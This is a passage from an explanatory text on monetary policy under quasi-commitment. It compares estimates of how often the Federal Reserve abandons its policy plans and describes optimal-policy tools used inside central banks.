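The models also differ in how much of the gain from commitment short plans achieve. Debortoli and Lakdawala (2016), in *How Credible Is the Federal Reserve?*, re-estimated a version of the Smets–Wouters model and found an inflation equivalent of 1.21 points a year under discretion and 1.09 points when $q$ is 0.81. Because the inflation equivalent is a square root, comparing losses requires squaring these figures, which shows that about 81% of the extra loss remains. Plans that last five quarters on average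 therefore achieve only about a fifth of the gain, while in the small model plans that last six quarters achieve almost four fifths. Neither article on the larger model isolates which of its features accounts for the difference.

How long plans must last also depends on the weight on output, even in the small model. With the original weight of about 0.05, a central bank that commits fully after a one-quarter shock lets the output gap shrink by 36% each quarter. With equal weights on output and inflation, the gap shrinks by only 9% each quarter. The promised recession is then milder but much longer, so achieving 90% of the gain from commitment requires plans that last fifty quarters on average, instead of fourteen.

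### How to recognise a leader's plan in the data

A central bank that keeps to its plan still responds to past shocks, and one that makes a new plan does not. Debortoli and Lakdawala show how this affects interest rates in a simple model where the central bank dislikes inflation, output gaps and deviations of the interest rate $i_t$ from normal. With the parameters of the cost-shock example and logarithmic utility, a bank that continues its plan sets

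$$i_t=1.13\,i_{t-1}+1.01\,(i_{t-1}-i_{t-2})+\phi_\pi\pi_t+\phi_u(u_t-u_{t-1}),$$

where $u_t$ is the output gap and the two $\phi$ coefficients depend on the bank's preferences. In a quarter when it makes a new plan, it sets

$$i_t=\phi_\pi\pi_t+\phi_uu_t.$$

The second case should use the level of the output gap, not the change as in the article, because a new plan sets the old multipliers to zero. Past interest rates matter only in the first case, so an econometrician can look for quarters in which policy suddenly stopped depending on past rates.

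Interest rates can be persistent for reasons other than commitment. The central bank may dislike changing them, shocks may fade slowly, or households may be slow to adjust their spending. The estimate of commitment depends on how much of the persistence each of these causes accounts for in the model.

Debortoli and colleagues simulated the Smets–Wouters model at several values of $q$ and then, as an econometrician might, fitted a simple interest-rate rule to the simulated data. The coefficient on last quarter's interest rate was 0.97 under full commitment, 0.93 with $q=0.9$ and 0.75 under discretion. For American data from 1970 to 2008 it was also 0.93. The central bank's preferences were the same in every simulation, so a change in an estimated rule may reflect a loss of credibility even if the bank's aims have not changed. The value of $q$ that best matched the estimated rule and several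 other features of the data was 0.90, which means plans last ten quarters on average.

### When the Federal Reserve may have started again

In September 2012, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke called it "an empirical question" whether the Fed had the credibility to persuade markets that it would follow through. Debortoli and Lakdawala, who quote him at the start of their article, estimated $q$ with Bayesian methods from seven quarterly series for 1966 to 2012, including output, wages, hours worked, inflation and the federal funds rate. They gave every value of $q$ between 0 and 1 equal prior probability. They also allowed the size of shocks to change over time, because a turbulent period could otherwise look like a broken plan.

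Their best estimate is 0.81, with a 90% interval from 0.78 to 0.85, so the Fed would make a new plan about once every five quarters. The estimate is no higher for the period from 1979 on, which contradicts the common view that the Fed came close to full commitment once Paul Volcker took over. Discretion fits their data far worse than quasi-commitment. They could not get the estimation under full commitment to converge properly, but its best fit was much worse than under discretion.

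Debortoli and Lakdawala also estimated when the Fed made new plans. The probability of a new plan exceeds 50% in five quarters: 1969 Q4, 1980 Q3, 1984 Q4, 1989 Q3 and 2008 Q4. It exceeds 40% in the first quarters of 1979 and 1993. They connect these dates to new chairmen and changes in operating procedures, but the match is loose. Volcker took office two quarters after the 1979 date. They connect the 1993 date with the Fed's new announcements of interest-rate targets, which began a year later.

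Five dates are also far fewer than the roughly 35 new plans one would expect from the Fed in those 186 quarters with $q=0.81$. Debortoli and Lakdawala explain that in calm times old promises hardly matter, so a new plan looks almost the same as the old one, and the estimated probability of a new plan stays near its average of 0.2. The method can therefore date a new plan only when abandoning the old one made a big difference.

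Another reason to doubt the 2008 date is that the model does not include the lower limit on interest rates. When the Fed could not cut rates as far as the old plan required, the resulting tight policy showed up in the estimates as a new plan. Ending the sample in mid-2007 avoids this problem and lowers the estimate of $q$ only slightly, to 0.78.

The early 1980s provide better evidence for quasi-commitment, because interest rates were higher than the model implies under either full commitment or discretion. Quasi-commitment can produce these higher rates because a promise that people doubt requires a tighter policy, while a central bank under discretion would not have made the promise.

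Debortoli and Lakdawala assume that new plans arrive at random, not when the temptation is greatest. They tested this by checking whether economic conditions predict the estimated probability of a new plan, and found no significant effect at the 10% level. But the result was close to significant ($p=0.104$ for all seven series together), and the test relies on probabilities estimated under the same assumption.

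### Discretion, commitment or a simple rule

Two other studies conclude that discretion describes the Fed best. Givens (2012), in *Estimating Central Bank Preferences under Commitment and Discretion*, estimated a small forward-looking model by maximum likelihood for the Volcker, Greenspan and Bernanke years and found that discretion fitted better than commitment. In later work, Chen, Kirsanova and Leith describe discretion as only marginally preferred in that article, while Debortoli and Lakdawala cite it to support their view that commitment fits much worse.

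Chen, Kirsanova and Leith (2017), in *How optimal is US monetary policy?*, compared more kinds of policy. They estimated a small model on US output growth, inflation and interest rates from 1961 to 2008, under discretion, commitment, quasi-commitment and simple interest-rate rules. In each case they allowed policy to change over time, through the weight on inflation in the loss function or, for the simple rules, through the rule's coefficients or inflation target.

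Discretion fitted the data best. On a standard scale for comparing models, the evidence favoring discretion was "strong" relative to simple rules and "decisive" relative to commitment. Under quasi-commitment, the estimated chance of a new plan each quarter was 29%, so a plan would last about ten months on average.

| Study | Model | Estimated $q$ | Average life of a plan | Best description of policy |
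|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debortoli and colleagues | Smets–Wouters | 0.90 | 10 quarters | did not test |
| Debortoli and Lakdawala | Smets–Wouters | 0.81 | 5 quarters | quasi-commitment |
| Chen and colleagues | small, three series | 0.71 | 3–4 quarters | discretion |
| Givens | small | did not estimate | – | discretion |

Debortoli and Lakdawala gave two reasons for their disagreement with an earlier version of the article by Chen and colleagues. That version used a simpler model with less data, and it allowed the Fed's preferences to change only under discretion, because nobody could yet solve a quasi-commitment model with changing preferences. Chen and colleagues have since developed a method for solving such a model, so the second reason no longer applies. They also defend their small model by arguing that the data can identify all its parameters, which is less certain for larger models.

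The two studies still differ crucially in whether they allow preferences to change. If the Fed became tougher on inflation in the early 1980s, a model with fixed preferences might wrongly classify the change as a new plan, while a model with changing preferences might make the reverse error if the Fed did make a new plan. In principle the two can be distinguished, because a central bank that becomes tougher makes inflation less volatile and output more volatile, whereas a loss of commitment worsens the whole trade-off. But with only a few such episodes in fifty years, the distinction is hard to draw in practice.

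The assumption about policy also changes what the estimates imply about households and firms. In the small model, the estimated strength of consumers' habits is 0.39 under discretion, 0.69 under commitment and 0.83 under a simple rule, where zero means no habits. The persistence in the data is the same in each case, but how much of it is attributed to habits depends on the model's other sources of persistence. Independent evidence on habits could therefore help narrow down which assumption about policy is right.

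The studies differ most on the 1970s. Chen and colleagues calculate that inflation would never have exceeded 2% that decade if the Fed had been able to commit. Debortoli and Lakdawala find that commitment would have lowered inflation, but not enough to keep it from being high. Both calculations keep the estimated shocks and change only the policy, so each result depends on its model's account of what caused the inflation.

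Both studies find that full commitment fits American data badly, and this finding is more secure than either study's conclusion about the alternatives. But the researchers tested commitment jointly with a loss function they had to assume. If the Fed had kept perfectly to a plan that served other aims, the estimates could have wrongly indicated that it broke its promises.

### Optimal plans inside central banks

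Central bank staff also calculate leader's plans to advise policy makers. Debortoli and colleagues tested their method on NEMO, the main model of Norway's central bank, and note that central banks widely use loss functions like theirs.

Federal Reserve staff run optimal-control simulations with FRB/US, a large model of the American economy. A common version puts equal penalties on squared deviations of inflation from 2%, squared deviations of unemployment from its long-run level, and squared changes in the federal funds rate. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's vice chair, presented paths from simulations of this kind in speeches in 2012. In these paths, the interest rate stayed near zero for longer than under standard simple rules, and inflation ran slightly above 2% for some years so that unemployment would fall faster.

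Such a path relies on commitment, because the Fed would later be tempted to raise rates early, and on people believing the promise. FRB/US can run with expectations that match the model's own forecasts, or with expectations that people form from past data using a small statistical model. With the second kind, the Fed plays a game against nature, and commitment has no value.

The European Central Bank's toolkit for constrained optimal policy projections finds the interest rate path with the lowest loss, without the user having to solve a full model each time. The user supplies a baseline forecast and a set of responses, which show how inflation, output and other variables would change if the bank announced a different interest rate for each future quarter. The toolkit can apply constraints, such as a lower limit on the interest rate, and can find the path under commitment, under discretion,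 or for a bank that can commit only for a limited time.

In this approach, the responses replace the follower's Euler equations. They already include the public's reaction to announcements, so the toolkit needs no separate assumption about expectations, but it still depends on the assumption about expectations in the model that produced the responses. If that model overstates how far ahead people look, the calculated plan will rely too heavily on promises about the distant future.
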